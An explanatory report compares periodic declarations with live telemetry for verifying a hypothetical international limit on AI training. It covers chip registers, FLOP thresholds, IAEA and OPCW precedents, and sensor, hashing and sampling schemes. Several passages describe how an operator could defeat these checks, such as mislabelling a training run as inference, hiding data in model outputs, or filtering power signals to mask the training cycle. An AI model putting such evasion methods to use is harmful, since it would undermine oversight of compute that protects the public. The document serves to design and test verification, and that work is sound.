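# Continuous telemetry versus periodic declarations for monitoring registered AI clusters

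## What is monitored, and the two ways of reporting it

An international agreement limiting AI training would need a way to check what large groups of AI chips are doing. The chips' operator or its government could file a report every quarter or year, or instruments at the site could send measurements to an international inspectorate almost as soon as they record them. Arms-control bodies have used both methods for decades, mostly to monitor nuclear material, explosions and missiles. As of December 2026, no treaty limits AI training and no international body inspects AI chips, so the evidence on AI comes from draft agreements, calculations and laboratory tests, and the operating experience comes from other treaties.

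In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to build a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year.

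The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation which holds that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, has published two versions of a draft agreement that illustrate what binding limits might look like. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a web draft, would create a new agency under a 15-member council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would put a council of the United States and China in charge. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist and call many of their numbers best guesses.

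### Registered clusters

Developers of large AI models use specialised chips, most of which NVIDIA designs, and connect thousands of them to work on one problem. A registered cluster is a networked group of these chips, above a set size, that a state has entered in a treaty register. Because chips differ in speed, cluster size is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

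Both versions of the MIRI draft set the threshold for registration at 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count together if they sit in the same place, if the data links between their separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if a network lets them share a job. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would therefore form a cluster that the state has to register, as would every supercomputer. Scher and colleagues add a memory test, under which a set of chips also meets the threshold if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. They want to stop people from spreading a forbidden computation over many sets that are each just below the limit on speed.

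The threshold of 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. A lower threshold would start to cover hobbyists and would be harder to enforce, because small groups of chips are harder to find. In both versions, the register lists each cluster above the threshold with its location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States must update the register at least every 90 days.

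### Training, inference and FLOP

A training run is a computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Inference is the use of a finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions. Both versions of the draft define training broadly to cover the initial training of a new model, later fine-tuning on a special task, and reinforcement learning, in which a model's parameters change in response to scores for its performance.

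Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so counting chips does not show what they are used for. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier research on verification points out that an operator can always claim its chips do only inference, and other states then need a way to check. They can look for physical differences, since large-scale training needs very fast communication between groups of chips and inference usually needs much less. MIRI concedes that indirect signs like these are difficult to make robust against a determined cheat, so they help most when the operator is not trying to hide anything.

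Scher and colleagues would limit training and leave inference mostly alone, partly because, they argue, it is much simpler to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous, such as research toward more powerful successors. They accepted the looser treatment of inference because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for such use to matter much. That judgement is now more than a year old, and they warned that monitoring would get harder the longer capabilities were allowed to advance.

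The limits are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training based on what the resulting model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, and a rule that applies only afterwards comes too late. The limits therefore use computation as a proxy. It is relatively easy to define and measure, and much of the recent progress in AI has come from using more of it.

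Both versions of the draft set the same thresholds:

- No new model may take more than 10^24 FLOP to train.
- No model that existed before the agreement may receive more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are allowed, but the state must report them before they start.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no report.

For scale, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. The ban would thus start below the amount of compute leading developers were already using when MIRI wrote it. To stop operators from shrinking the total by using smaller number formats, each operation counts in the format actually used or as its 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total.

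Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24. The 16-chip line therefore makes a prohibited run very slow on a set of chips small enough to go unregistered. On the same assumptions, 10^24 FLOP comes to about 280,000 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one H100 working for one hour). Data centres can log chip-hours directly, whereas they usually have to work out FLOP from other measurements.

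FLOP limits become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. After three years, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 2.7 × 10^25. Both versions respond by restricting research into better training methods and letting officials change the thresholds. An inspectorate might therefore have to look for ever smaller runs.

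### What the inspectorate has to establish

An inspectorate has to find out which chips exist and where they are, and whether they have carried out a prohibited training run.

For a small cluster, an accurate register of the chips is enough to rule out some large training runs. The three eight-chip servers, for example, would complete under 4 × 10^23 FLOP even if all 24 chips ran at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic for 90 days, so they cannot have finished a run of 10^24 FLOP within the quarter. The register does not show that they stayed under the 10^23 limit for further training of old models, or rule out a run that continues over several quarters. For a cluster of thousands of chips, the maximum possible computation is so high that the register rules out almost nothing, and the inspectorate needs evidence of how the chips were used.

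That evidence has to cover a stretch of time, because the thresholds apply to a running total and a team can pause a run, save the model's parameters and resume later. A single inspection shows only what the chips were doing at the time. A total of chip-hours covers the whole period but does not distinguish 280,000 chip-hours of inference from the same amount of training. The inspectorate needs to know both how much computing took place and what kind it was.

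For permitted runs, the inspectorate must also confirm that the run on the chips is the one the operator described. In the web draft, the agency receives the training code and an estimate of the FLOP. If it has not responded within 30 days, the run may go ahead unless the agency asks for more time. The version by Scher and colleagues is stricter, requiring both American and Chinese inspectors to be at the site and approve the run in writing.

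This comparison covers only registered clusters, because neither periodic reports nor live measurements from registered sites will find an unregistered one. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents by their size and power use. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. For those they rely on sales records, police work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected violations.

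### Declarations and telemetry

A periodic declaration is a report, filed at fixed intervals, that states what chips a cluster holds and what its operator used them for. It can be little more than an inventory, or it can include a workload declaration, which lists the computing jobs that ran, which chips they ran on and when. The monitored side writes the declaration, so its value depends on how well the inspectorate can test it, for instance by rerunning a sample of the listed jobs on trusted hardware and comparing the results.

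Telemetry is data that instruments, such as a sensor on a power cable or a counter inside a chip, record automatically and transmit elsewhere. It is near-real-time if it reaches the inspectorate within seconds to hours. No official has to write each report, which removes one opportunity to lie, but someone could still tamper with the instrument or feed it a false signal. The inspectorate also has to interpret the readings. A power meter shows that the chips are busy, but the inspectorate must infer from the pattern of power use whether they are training a model.

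Both versions of the MIRI draft oblige states to accept "continuous on-site verification" of chip use, by methods that may include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and workload declarations. The word "continuous" causes some confusion, but the commitment covers verification at the site and does not require a live feed out of the country. Scher and colleagues expect current remote technology to have security holes that chip owners could exploit, and they would keep monitoring on site, or switch the chips off, until better technology exists.

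### Four choices that are easy to run together

Designing a monitoring system involves four decisions: how often to record data, how soon to deliver them, how much detail to include, and who holds the data. People who argue for or against "continuous monitoring" often have only one of these in mind.

Suppose a meter measures a cluster's power use once a second and stores the readings in a sealed box on site, which an inspector collects every 90 days. The meter takes nearly eight million readings between collections, so recording is continuous for practical purposes, but delivery is quarterly. If the operator starts a forbidden run on day 2 and finishes it on day 9, the box may contain an excellent record of it, but the inspectorate won't see that record until day 90, 81 days after the model was finished. If the same meter were connected to a network, the inspectorate would get the same record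 within seconds.

The recording interval limits what an inspectorate can find out, and the delivery delay limits how soon it can act. A gap in recording is permanent, because nobody can go back and measure last month's power use. A delay in delivery does a great deal of harm if the purpose is to stop a violation, but less if it is to prove one afterwards. Delay also means that the stored data have to survive intact, so the device storing them must be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find. MIRI lists a version of this arrangement as an option, in which data centres would log their chip activity for later auditing.

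A live feed can be coarse, such as one total a day, and a yearly report can be detailed, covering every job and every chip. The data delivered can also be less detailed than the data recorded, and some recent proposals would have AI companies keep detailed records and publish coarse ones. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. In a fuller design, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, have each company log every job in a database with its type, user, model and chip-hours, and publish only the share of computing power going to each use. One of their example disclosures gives only a few percentages, including 66% for research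 that makes models more capable.

These schemes are for companies and are not part of a treaty, but states could make the same reduction. Readers of the percentages would then have to trust whoever did the sorting. Dean and Larsen do not think their baseline method is robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, but they argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

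The two versions of the MIRI draft differ most plainly on the remaining choice, who holds the data. Both send information about declared training runs to a central body. In the web draft, the agency keeps that information confidential unless it concludes that a run violates the treaty, in which case it gives all parties enough to judge for themselves. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the central body passes the information to the United States and China so that each can do its own checking, which means that two rival governments would read a third country's reports. To protect the most sensitive material, that version lets inspectors examine training code and data at the facility but bars them from taking storage devices or data out.

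## How periodic declarations work

A periodic declaration starts with an operator's own records. A national authority compiles the records from every site in the country into a report, and the inspectorate compares the report with its other information. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has run such a system for nuclear material for more than half a century, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has run one for the chemical industry since 1997. MIRI cites both regimes as precedents for its draft agreement.

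### From the plant's books to the inspector

The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model agreement for states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, has each state divide its nuclear sites into accounting zones called material balance areas. Most facilities form a single area. Whenever uranium or plutonium enters or leaves an area, the operator records the batch, the date and the sender or recipient, keeps the record for at least five years, and informs the national authority. In the United States, an operator has ten days to report material it has received, according to the federal rule on FindLaw.

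The national authority must report each change to the IAEA within 30 days after the end of the month in which it happened, so a report of a delivery on the first of a month can take two months to arrive. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) advises that the authority be independent of the operators, which gives the report one check before it leaves the country. That check does little if the government itself is cheating. The IAEA compares the situation to that of a bank, which has outside auditors as well as its own, partly in case the management is taking the money.

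From time to time the operator also counts or measures everything in the area. The amount it should find, called the book inventory, is the last count plus everything that came in, minus everything that went out. If an area held 500 kilograms of uranium at the last count, then received 120 and shipped 100, the book inventory is 520 kilograms. If the new count finds 517, the missing 3 kilograms are "material unaccounted for". The state must report the balance within 30 days of the count, along with a list of every batch present.

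The IAEA does not treat such a difference as proof that someone diverted material. Measurement errors make a small difference normal at a plant that processes powders or liquids, while the expected difference is zero at a site that only handles countable items. Chips are countable and have serial numbers, so a chip register should be easier to check than a uranium plant's records, and even one missing chip would need an explanation.

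The IAEA keeps its own running account from these reports and sends the state a statement of it twice a year. It can ask the state to clarify any report. If a state finds a mistake, it files a correction, and the IAEA keeps a record of every change. Inspectors visit to compare the reports with the operator's records, measure the material themselves and test the operator's instruments. If the IAEA still finds the state's information inadequate, it may carry out a special inspection, which can extend to places not covered by routine inspections.

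### Annual declarations of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but leaves companies free to make chemicals that could also go into them. It sorts these chemicals into three lists. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses, Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals with modest commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. The convention's verification rules, as the OPCW publishes them, set these deadlines:

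| | Who declares | Last year's activity | Next year's plans | Notice of a routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | The few facilities allowed to make them | Within 90 days after the year ends | At least 90 days before the year starts | Depends on the facility |
| Schedule 2 | Sites above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Within 90 days after the year ends | At least 60 days before the year starts | At least 48 hours |
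| Schedule 3 | Sites producing more than 30 tonnes | Within 90 days after the year ends | At least 60 days before the year starts | At least 120 hours |

If a Schedule 2 or 3 plant adds an activity after the state has declared the plant's plans, the state must declare the addition at least five days before it begins. Inspectors can compare the declared plans with the later account of what the plant did, and can visit when the plant is due to be making a particular chemical. If states declared only the past year's activities, inspectors could learn of an activity almost 15 months after it happened.

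States also declare how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical they traded with every other country. If one state reports exporting 50 tonnes to a neighbour and the neighbour reports importing 30, at least one of the figures is wrong. The OPCW learns of the mismatch without visiting either state, but it still has to find out which figure is wrong.

Inspections are fairly rare for much of the chemical industry. For Schedule 3 sites and other declared chemical plants combined, a state receives at most three inspections a year plus 5% of the number of declared sites, with a cap of 20. In a state with 1,000 such sites, the average site would therefore be inspected at most once every 50 years. The OPCW picks these sites by weighted random selection, so a plant can't rule out an inspection soon, but in most years most declarations are not checked on site.

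Deciding what to declare can also be difficult. The revised edition of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) added a flowchart to help officials decide whether a substance is a "discrete organic chemical", a broad class that brings many ordinary plants under the rules. An AI treaty would need similar guidance. Reinforcement learning, for example, could be hard to classify because it spends much of its computing on generating outputs, which looks like inference, and the rest on changing the model's parameters.

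### The register in the MIRI draft

Both versions of the MIRI draft give each state 120 days after the agreement enters into force to find its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, move them into declared facilities and submit its first register. The state must then update this list of sites, chips and connections at least every 90 days.

States also have to give 14 days' notice before they move AI chips, at home or abroad. Scher and colleagues require the central body to approve the move, while *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires only that the agency have the chance to watch it. Both make an exception for emergencies, which the state reports as soon as it can.

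The inspectorate could use these notices to keep its own book inventory. If a site registered 4,096 chips in January and gave notice of 512 arrivals and no departures, the April register should show 4,608. Broken chips would stay in the count, because both versions treat defective and retired chips as working until the inspectorate has certified their destruction. Without that rule, an operator could write off good chips as scrap and use them elsewhere.

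Scher and colleagues also consider a staged start, in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. Inspectors would learn about the largest sites first, but states would have more time to hide smaller ones.

The register has no field for what the chips are doing. Both versions list workload declarations elsewhere, as one of several methods the inspectorate may choose, but neither specifies their form or frequency. This is a large gap, because at a big site the chip inventory rules out almost no uses. Other proposals have the same weakness. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a chip location registry and five include reporting of computing use, but only three of those five also include rerunning declared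 jobs to check the reports.

Under the web draft, a state concerned about another state's declaration notifies that state, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, a majority of the 15-member council can order a challenge inspection, and the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Those searches would make it hard to remove chips but would do little to stop an operator from deleting files.

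Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a wider inventory modelled on the IAEA's list of batches. It would cover processors, memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling systems as well as AI chips. Krawec thinks the idea is sound but rates its present feasibility as low, because no international body can compel companies to file.

### Reporting rules in the United States and the European Union

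The nearest domestic equivalent was a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to carry out part of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), companies would have had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as clusters with connections of at least 300 gigabits per second and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. That capacity is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, some 6,000 times the threshold in the MIRI draft.

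The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would have required companies to report every quarter on the past three months and their plans for the next six. The reports would have described training activities, who held the finished model's parameters, how the company protected them, and the results of safety tests. A company that dropped out of scope would still have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report, making it harder for a cluster to disappear from the record unnoticed. The department could also have sent companies questions to answer within 30 days, then requests for clarification to answer within seven.

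The rule never took effect under that order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final version. It was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The government did get one round of answers from a compulsory survey that the department sent in January 2024 to companies it believed were developing such models.

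The European Union also requires yearly reports on data centres, but its aim is to save energy. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. A 2024 regulation set the first deadline at 15 September 2024 and later ones at 15 May each year from 2025. Operators report information such as floor area, electricity and water use, and the share of their energy that is renewable. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

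Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the EU threshold corresponds to roughly 500. That is far below the American threshold and much closer to what a treaty would need. However, an annual electricity total does not show whether the chips were training a model, though it could help disprove a claim that they had been switched off.

### One false entry

Suppose an operator has a registered cluster of 1,024 H100s and uses it for a prohibited training run of 10^24 FLOP. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, the run takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or a little over 11 days. At the end of the quarter, the operator files a workload declaration that lists those hours as customer inference.

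Nobody could discover the lie from the declaration alone. The register is correct because all 1,024 chips are still in place, and the chip-hour total is correct because the operator has changed only the description of the work. The electricity bill probably fits as well, since the chips were busy either way.

False declarations are easier to detect in nuclear accounting. If someone removes plutonium from a store and falsifies the books, the plutonium is still missing at the next count. Training a model doesn't use up any chips, so counting them afterwards can't reveal a false entry about how they were used. The inspectorate can only compare the entry with other evidence, such as network logs, customers' bills, employees' memories or the result of rerunning the job.

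The declaration commits the operator to one account of how it used its chips. Without it, an operator confronted with suspicious network logs could attribute them to a hardware test or a small, permitted training run. Once it has declared 11 days of inference for customers, it has to defend that claim, and a single customer's records may be enough to disprove it.

A false entry can also be a breach in its own right. Both versions of the MIRI draft require an "accurate" register, so a state that lists the wrong chips has broken the agreement whatever it did with them. The inspectorate would not need to prove that a run passed 10^24 FLOP, which is much harder. Neither version requires workload declarations to be accurate, although the web draft protects whistleblowers who report falsified declarations. A finished treaty would need to make a false workload entry a violation. It would also need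 a rule for honest mistakes, perhaps like the IAEA's, under which a state can correct its reports but cannot erase the earlier version.

Inspectors can test the entry independently by rerunning jobs, if the operator hands over the model, the inputs and the claimed outputs. If the operator made up the outputs, they will not match the rerun's. Inspectors would also have to time the job, since an operator could list real jobs and exaggerate how long they took.

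The inspectorate would rerun only a sample of jobs, so its chance of catching a false declaration depends on how much of the declaration is false. Over 90 days the 1,024 chips provide about 2.2 million chip-hours, of which the hidden run used about 13%. If the declared jobs are equally long and rerunning a false one always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, where *f* is the false share and *n* the number of jobs rerun. Twenty reruns would have about a 93% chance of catching this operator.

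On a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the same run would use only 0.13% of the quarter's chip-hours. Twenty reruns would then have a less than 3% chance of catching it, and the inspectorate would need about 2,300 for a 95% chance. Sampling is therefore weakest at the largest sites, unless inspectors have other information about which jobs to pick.

No declaration can prove that it is complete. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a treaty to bring most existing chips under control through declarations, but think the rest will have to be detected. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that identify the corporate owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The other 4.5 million include chips in China and those of smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. When states submitted their first registers, inspectors would have no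 full list to check them against.

### Cost, disclosure and legal precedent

The best argument for declarations is that states already accept them. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the main naval powers gave each other inventories of their largest warships. The United States passed a law in 1998 and wrote regulations to make its companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Commerce Department based its proposed AI rule on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony to assess the defence industry. A treaty could draw on these domestic powers, although the US government would still need a legal basis for sending the information abroad.

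Declarations can also reveal little. Schedule 3 plants report their output only in broad bands, so a plant that made 1,100 tonnes and one that made 9,900 both report "1,000 to 10,000 tonnes". When other states ask about Schedule 2 plants, the OPCW gives them the plants' names, locations and chemicals, but not current production quantities. Nuclear operators need not report movements inside a material balance area. A state can also ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive step, so that the IAEA can account for what goes in and out without seeing the process.

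If AI operators reported chip-hours in bands as wide as those in chemical declarations, a cluster that used 3 million chip-hours in a quarter could add a prohibited run of 280,000 and stay in the same band. The details that would expose the run, such as which jobs ran on which chips, are what companies would most like to keep private.

There is less evidence on cost. The Commerce Department estimated that no more than 15 companies were above its thresholds, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, but that figure doesn't show how much each would have spent on filing. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would cover far more operators, many of them small. The paperwork should be light, since data centres need to know what equipment they own anyway and a list of 100,000 serial numbers takes up only a few megabytes. Most of the expense would probably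 come from checking the declarations, which would take inspectors, trusted hardware for reruns and national authorities with enough staff to question what operators submit.

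## How a live data feed works, and how much data it produces

An operator can write a false workload declaration that agrees with the chip register, the chip-hour total and the electricity bill. To catch it, the inspectorate needs evidence that the operator did not write, such as readings from instruments at the site. But each reading goes through several steps before an inspector sees it, and a cheating operator needs to interfere with only one of them.

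### From the sensor to the inspector

No treaty body has run the whole chain on AI chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built the middle part for a single NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100, to test whether the current flowing into the chip matched the work its operator had declared.

The sensor was a coil around one of the chip's power cables. A changing current creates a changing magnetic field, which the coil converts into a small voltage, so nobody had to cut the cable or install software on the chip. The coil responds only to changes in current, so it can measure how the chip's activity varies but not how much power the chip draws overall.

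A recorder turned the coil's signal into 16-bit numbers, 199,808 of them every second. For a treaty, the recorder would also timestamp and number each block of readings, so that a missing or repeated block would be easy to detect.

Kimpson's experiment did not include the next step, digital signing. The recorder would use a secret number, called a key, to compute a short code, called a signature, from each block. Anyone with the matching public key could then check that the signature was made with the recorder's key and that no reading in the block had changed since. The signature would not prove that the coil was around the right cable.

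The next step is to reduce the data. Kimpson cut the recording into five-second windows of about a million readings and summarized each in 25 numbers describing how the current fluctuated. If each number takes four bytes, a window shrinks from two megabytes to 100 bytes. Under a treaty, the instrument would then send these summaries to the inspectorate. It could instead do the comparison itself, inside a sealed box, and send only the alarms.

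The inspectorate needs a record of permitted activity to compare the summaries with. Kimpson recorded the chip doing only what the operator had declared, which was reading users' prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. A statistical model fitted to those recordings then scored each new window by how different it looked from the declared work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that only 5% of a separate batch of permitted recordings scored above it. The alternative is to fit a model to labelled examples of both training and inference, but then the inspectorate has to guess in advance how an operator might disguise a training run.

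The monitor started a new window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows scored too high. The alarm ended after five normal windows in a row.

The alarm means only that the current did not look like the declared work. The cause could be a prohibited run, a software update or a faulty probe, so a human reviewer has to investigate. The reviewer would check the time of the alarm against the declaration, look at other sensors, question the operator and, if necessary, send inspectors.

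False alarms could easily overwhelm the reviewers. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 a day. One alarm is far too few to estimate a rate from, but even a rate a thousand times lower would leave about 270 cases a day. The inspectorate would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for groups of connected chips that raise alarms together, since a large training run keeps many chips busy at once. A new type of permitted work could also set off alarms across a whole group, so the operator would need to declare it, and the inspectorate to record it, before it started.

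### What each signal shows

The least intrusive instrument is a power meter on the cable that supplies the whole site. When many chips train one model, they all calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with the cycle. Inference has no such regular cycle, because servers regroup users' requests at every step.

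Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, calculated that a meter can detect the beat of AI training in a datacentre's power draw if it takes at least two readings a second and averages over no more than half a second. A longer average would smooth it out.

A site meter can't identify which chips are training or which model they are training. Other equipment with a similar cycle can look like training. Kimpson and colleagues tested their method on simulated power data in which one run accounted for 90% of the peak AI power, so it is unclear how well the method would find a run that uses a small share of a large site's power. The inspectorate has to trust the meter and its seal, and has to be sure that no generators or extra cables bypass the meter.

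Probes at each chip give a much finer picture, good enough in laboratory tests to separate most training from inference. They still don't show whether the treaty permits a given model. Installing them means opening every server and attaching a probe to every chip, and Kimpson and colleagues expect that a realistic agreement would rarely allow inspectors such close access. In their test, the operator could run any software on the chip but could not touch the probe. A real inspectorate would need locks, seals and cameras to keep operators from tampering with the probes.

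Network taps copy the data passing through a cable. Taps between the chips could capture the numbers that the chips exchange during training, which inspectors could check against the declared work. Taps at the edge of the site capture everything that enters or leaves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for the edge. It would strip out parts of the data stream where an operator could hide messages, release the data on a fixed schedule so that the timing can't carry messages either, and compute fingerprints of the contents for the inspectorate.

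The edge device makes it hard to get the result of a forbidden computation out of the building, but it does not stop the computation itself. AI models can word an answer in many ways, so an operator could still hide information in the choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, the operator of a 200,000-chip cluster could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. The inspectorate also has to know that the tapped cables are the only way out, with no hidden radio or spare fibre.

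The chips already measure their own power use, memory use and how busy they are, and ordinary software can read those counters every second. This is cheap because it needs no new hardware, but the operator controls the software that reads the counters and could report invented values. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider features built into the chip potentially the most revealing source, because the chip could log exactly what it ran.

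Some newer chips can check their own software when they start and sign a statement of what they are running, using a key stored inside the chip. The inspectorate then has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and trust that the operator has not extracted the key. The operator has the chip in its own building, with time and tools to attack it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

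Cameras and seals show whether somebody has opened a server, moved a chip or unplugged a probe. This protects the other instruments, but it gives no information about computation. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors counting the chips at a data centre once and then leaving cameras to confirm that none are removed. This could start immediately, but it depends on an accurate first count.

### The data from 100,000 chips

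The signals differ enormously in size. The table gives the uncompressed size of each for a site with 100,000 chips. The register entry for each chip takes 50 bytes, enough for a serial number, a type and a location. A terabyte (TB) is 1,000 gigabytes, a petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes and an exabyte (EB) is 1,000 petabytes.

| | Size of the data | Per day | Per 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly register | 100,000 chips × 50 bytes | – | 5 MB |
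| Site power meter | 1,000 readings × 4 bytes, every second | 0.35 GB | 31 GB |
| Chip counters | 100,000 chips × 10 counters × 8 bytes, every second | 0.69 TB | 62 TB |
| Chip current at Kimpson's rate | 100,000 chips × 199,808 readings × 2 bytes, every second | 3.5 PB | 311 PB |
| Chip current at 10 million readings a second | 100,000 chips × 10 million readings × 2 bytes, every second | 173 PB | 15.6 EB |

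A day has 86,400 seconds, so the site meter produces 1,000 × 4 × 86,400 = 345.6 million bytes a day. The counters produce 100,000 × 10 × 8 = 8 million bytes a second, or about 691 billion a day. In the last row, each chip produces 20 million bytes a second, or about 1.73 TB a day, so 100,000 chips produce about 173 PB a day.

The rate of 10 million readings comes from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, in which Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded an H200's current at about that speed in five-second pieces. Their published data set has 1,610 recordings, and continuous monitoring of a single chip would produce as much data in a little over two hours.

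The site meter needs a connection of 32 kilobits a second, less than an old digital telephone call. The counters need 64 megabits a second, which many home internet connections can manage. The raw current readings would need 16 terabits a second, or 160 of the 100-gigabit links that Cankaya and colleagues describe as typical at the edge of a data centre.

A live feed can be small. A thousand readings a second is about 500 times the rate Kimpson and colleagues need to detect the repeating pattern of a training run. At two readings a second, the meter would produce 0.7 MB a day, and after 90 days the file would be only about 12 times the size of the register.

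### Where to reduce the data

Raw current data has to be reduced within the rack, because sending it further would require a second network almost as capable as the first. With Kimpson's method, each chip produces 25 four-byte numbers per second, which comes to about 0.86 TB a day for the site. That is roughly the same volume as the counters produce, and an ordinary connection could carry it.

Reducing the data to 25 numbers discards evidence that the inspectorate might want later. The numbers are adapted from ones that Gargiulo and Kulp chose because they help separate training from inference. If someone later invents a disguise that doesn't affect those numbers, inspectors can't look for it in the earlier raw data, because nobody kept it. Inspectors also have to trust the software that does the reducing, since a corrupted version could make a suspicious signal look normal in the summaries.

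One answer is to keep the raw recordings in a sealed box on site. At Kimpson's rate, 90 days of current readings from one chip take up 3.1 TB, about one ordinary hard drive. At 10 million readings a second, they take up 155 TB per chip, which is impractical for 100,000 chips. The box could instead keep a random one in a thousand windows of the recording, and visiting inspectors could recompute the summaries for those windows and compare them with the ones the box sent.

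Cankaya and colleagues would leave the full data with the operator and send the inspectorate only hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a piece of data, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same hash. Months later, the inspectorate can demand the original data behind any hash, and the operator can't substitute something more innocent.

If a fully loaded inference cluster sends out about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per chip every second, each in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, then 100,000 chips produce about 3.5 PB a day. If the monitoring device computed one 32-byte hash for every megabyte, the inspectorate would receive only about 110 GB a day.

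The operator then has to store the originals for as long as the treaty requires, and a facility that both sides trust has to check the ones the inspectorate picks. The odds of catching a misreported record follow the same formula as for rerunning declared jobs. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that had misreported 0.1% of its records.

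Hashes also can't set off an alarm, because they look random whatever the data contain. A feed of hashes reaches the inspectorate within seconds, but a violation is found only when someone checks the right hash, so the feed detects cheating about as slowly as a periodic declaration does. The feed is still useful because it commits the operator to a record before the operator knows what inspectors will ask about. To detect violations quickly, the inspectorate would need a signal it can interpret on arrival, such as readings from a site meter or summaries of each chip's current.

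### Where the chain breaks

The operator can start by giving an untampered instrument a false signal. It could reroute a cable around the meter, or run a harmless load on the probed cable while the real work happens elsewhere. For a site meter, it could put equipment between the meter and the chips that smooths the power. Kimpson and colleagues point out that if the power supply suppresses a narrow band of frequencies near the training beat, the signal disappears while the rest of the power pattern looks the same. Digital signatures don't prevent this, because the recorder signs whatever signal it receives.

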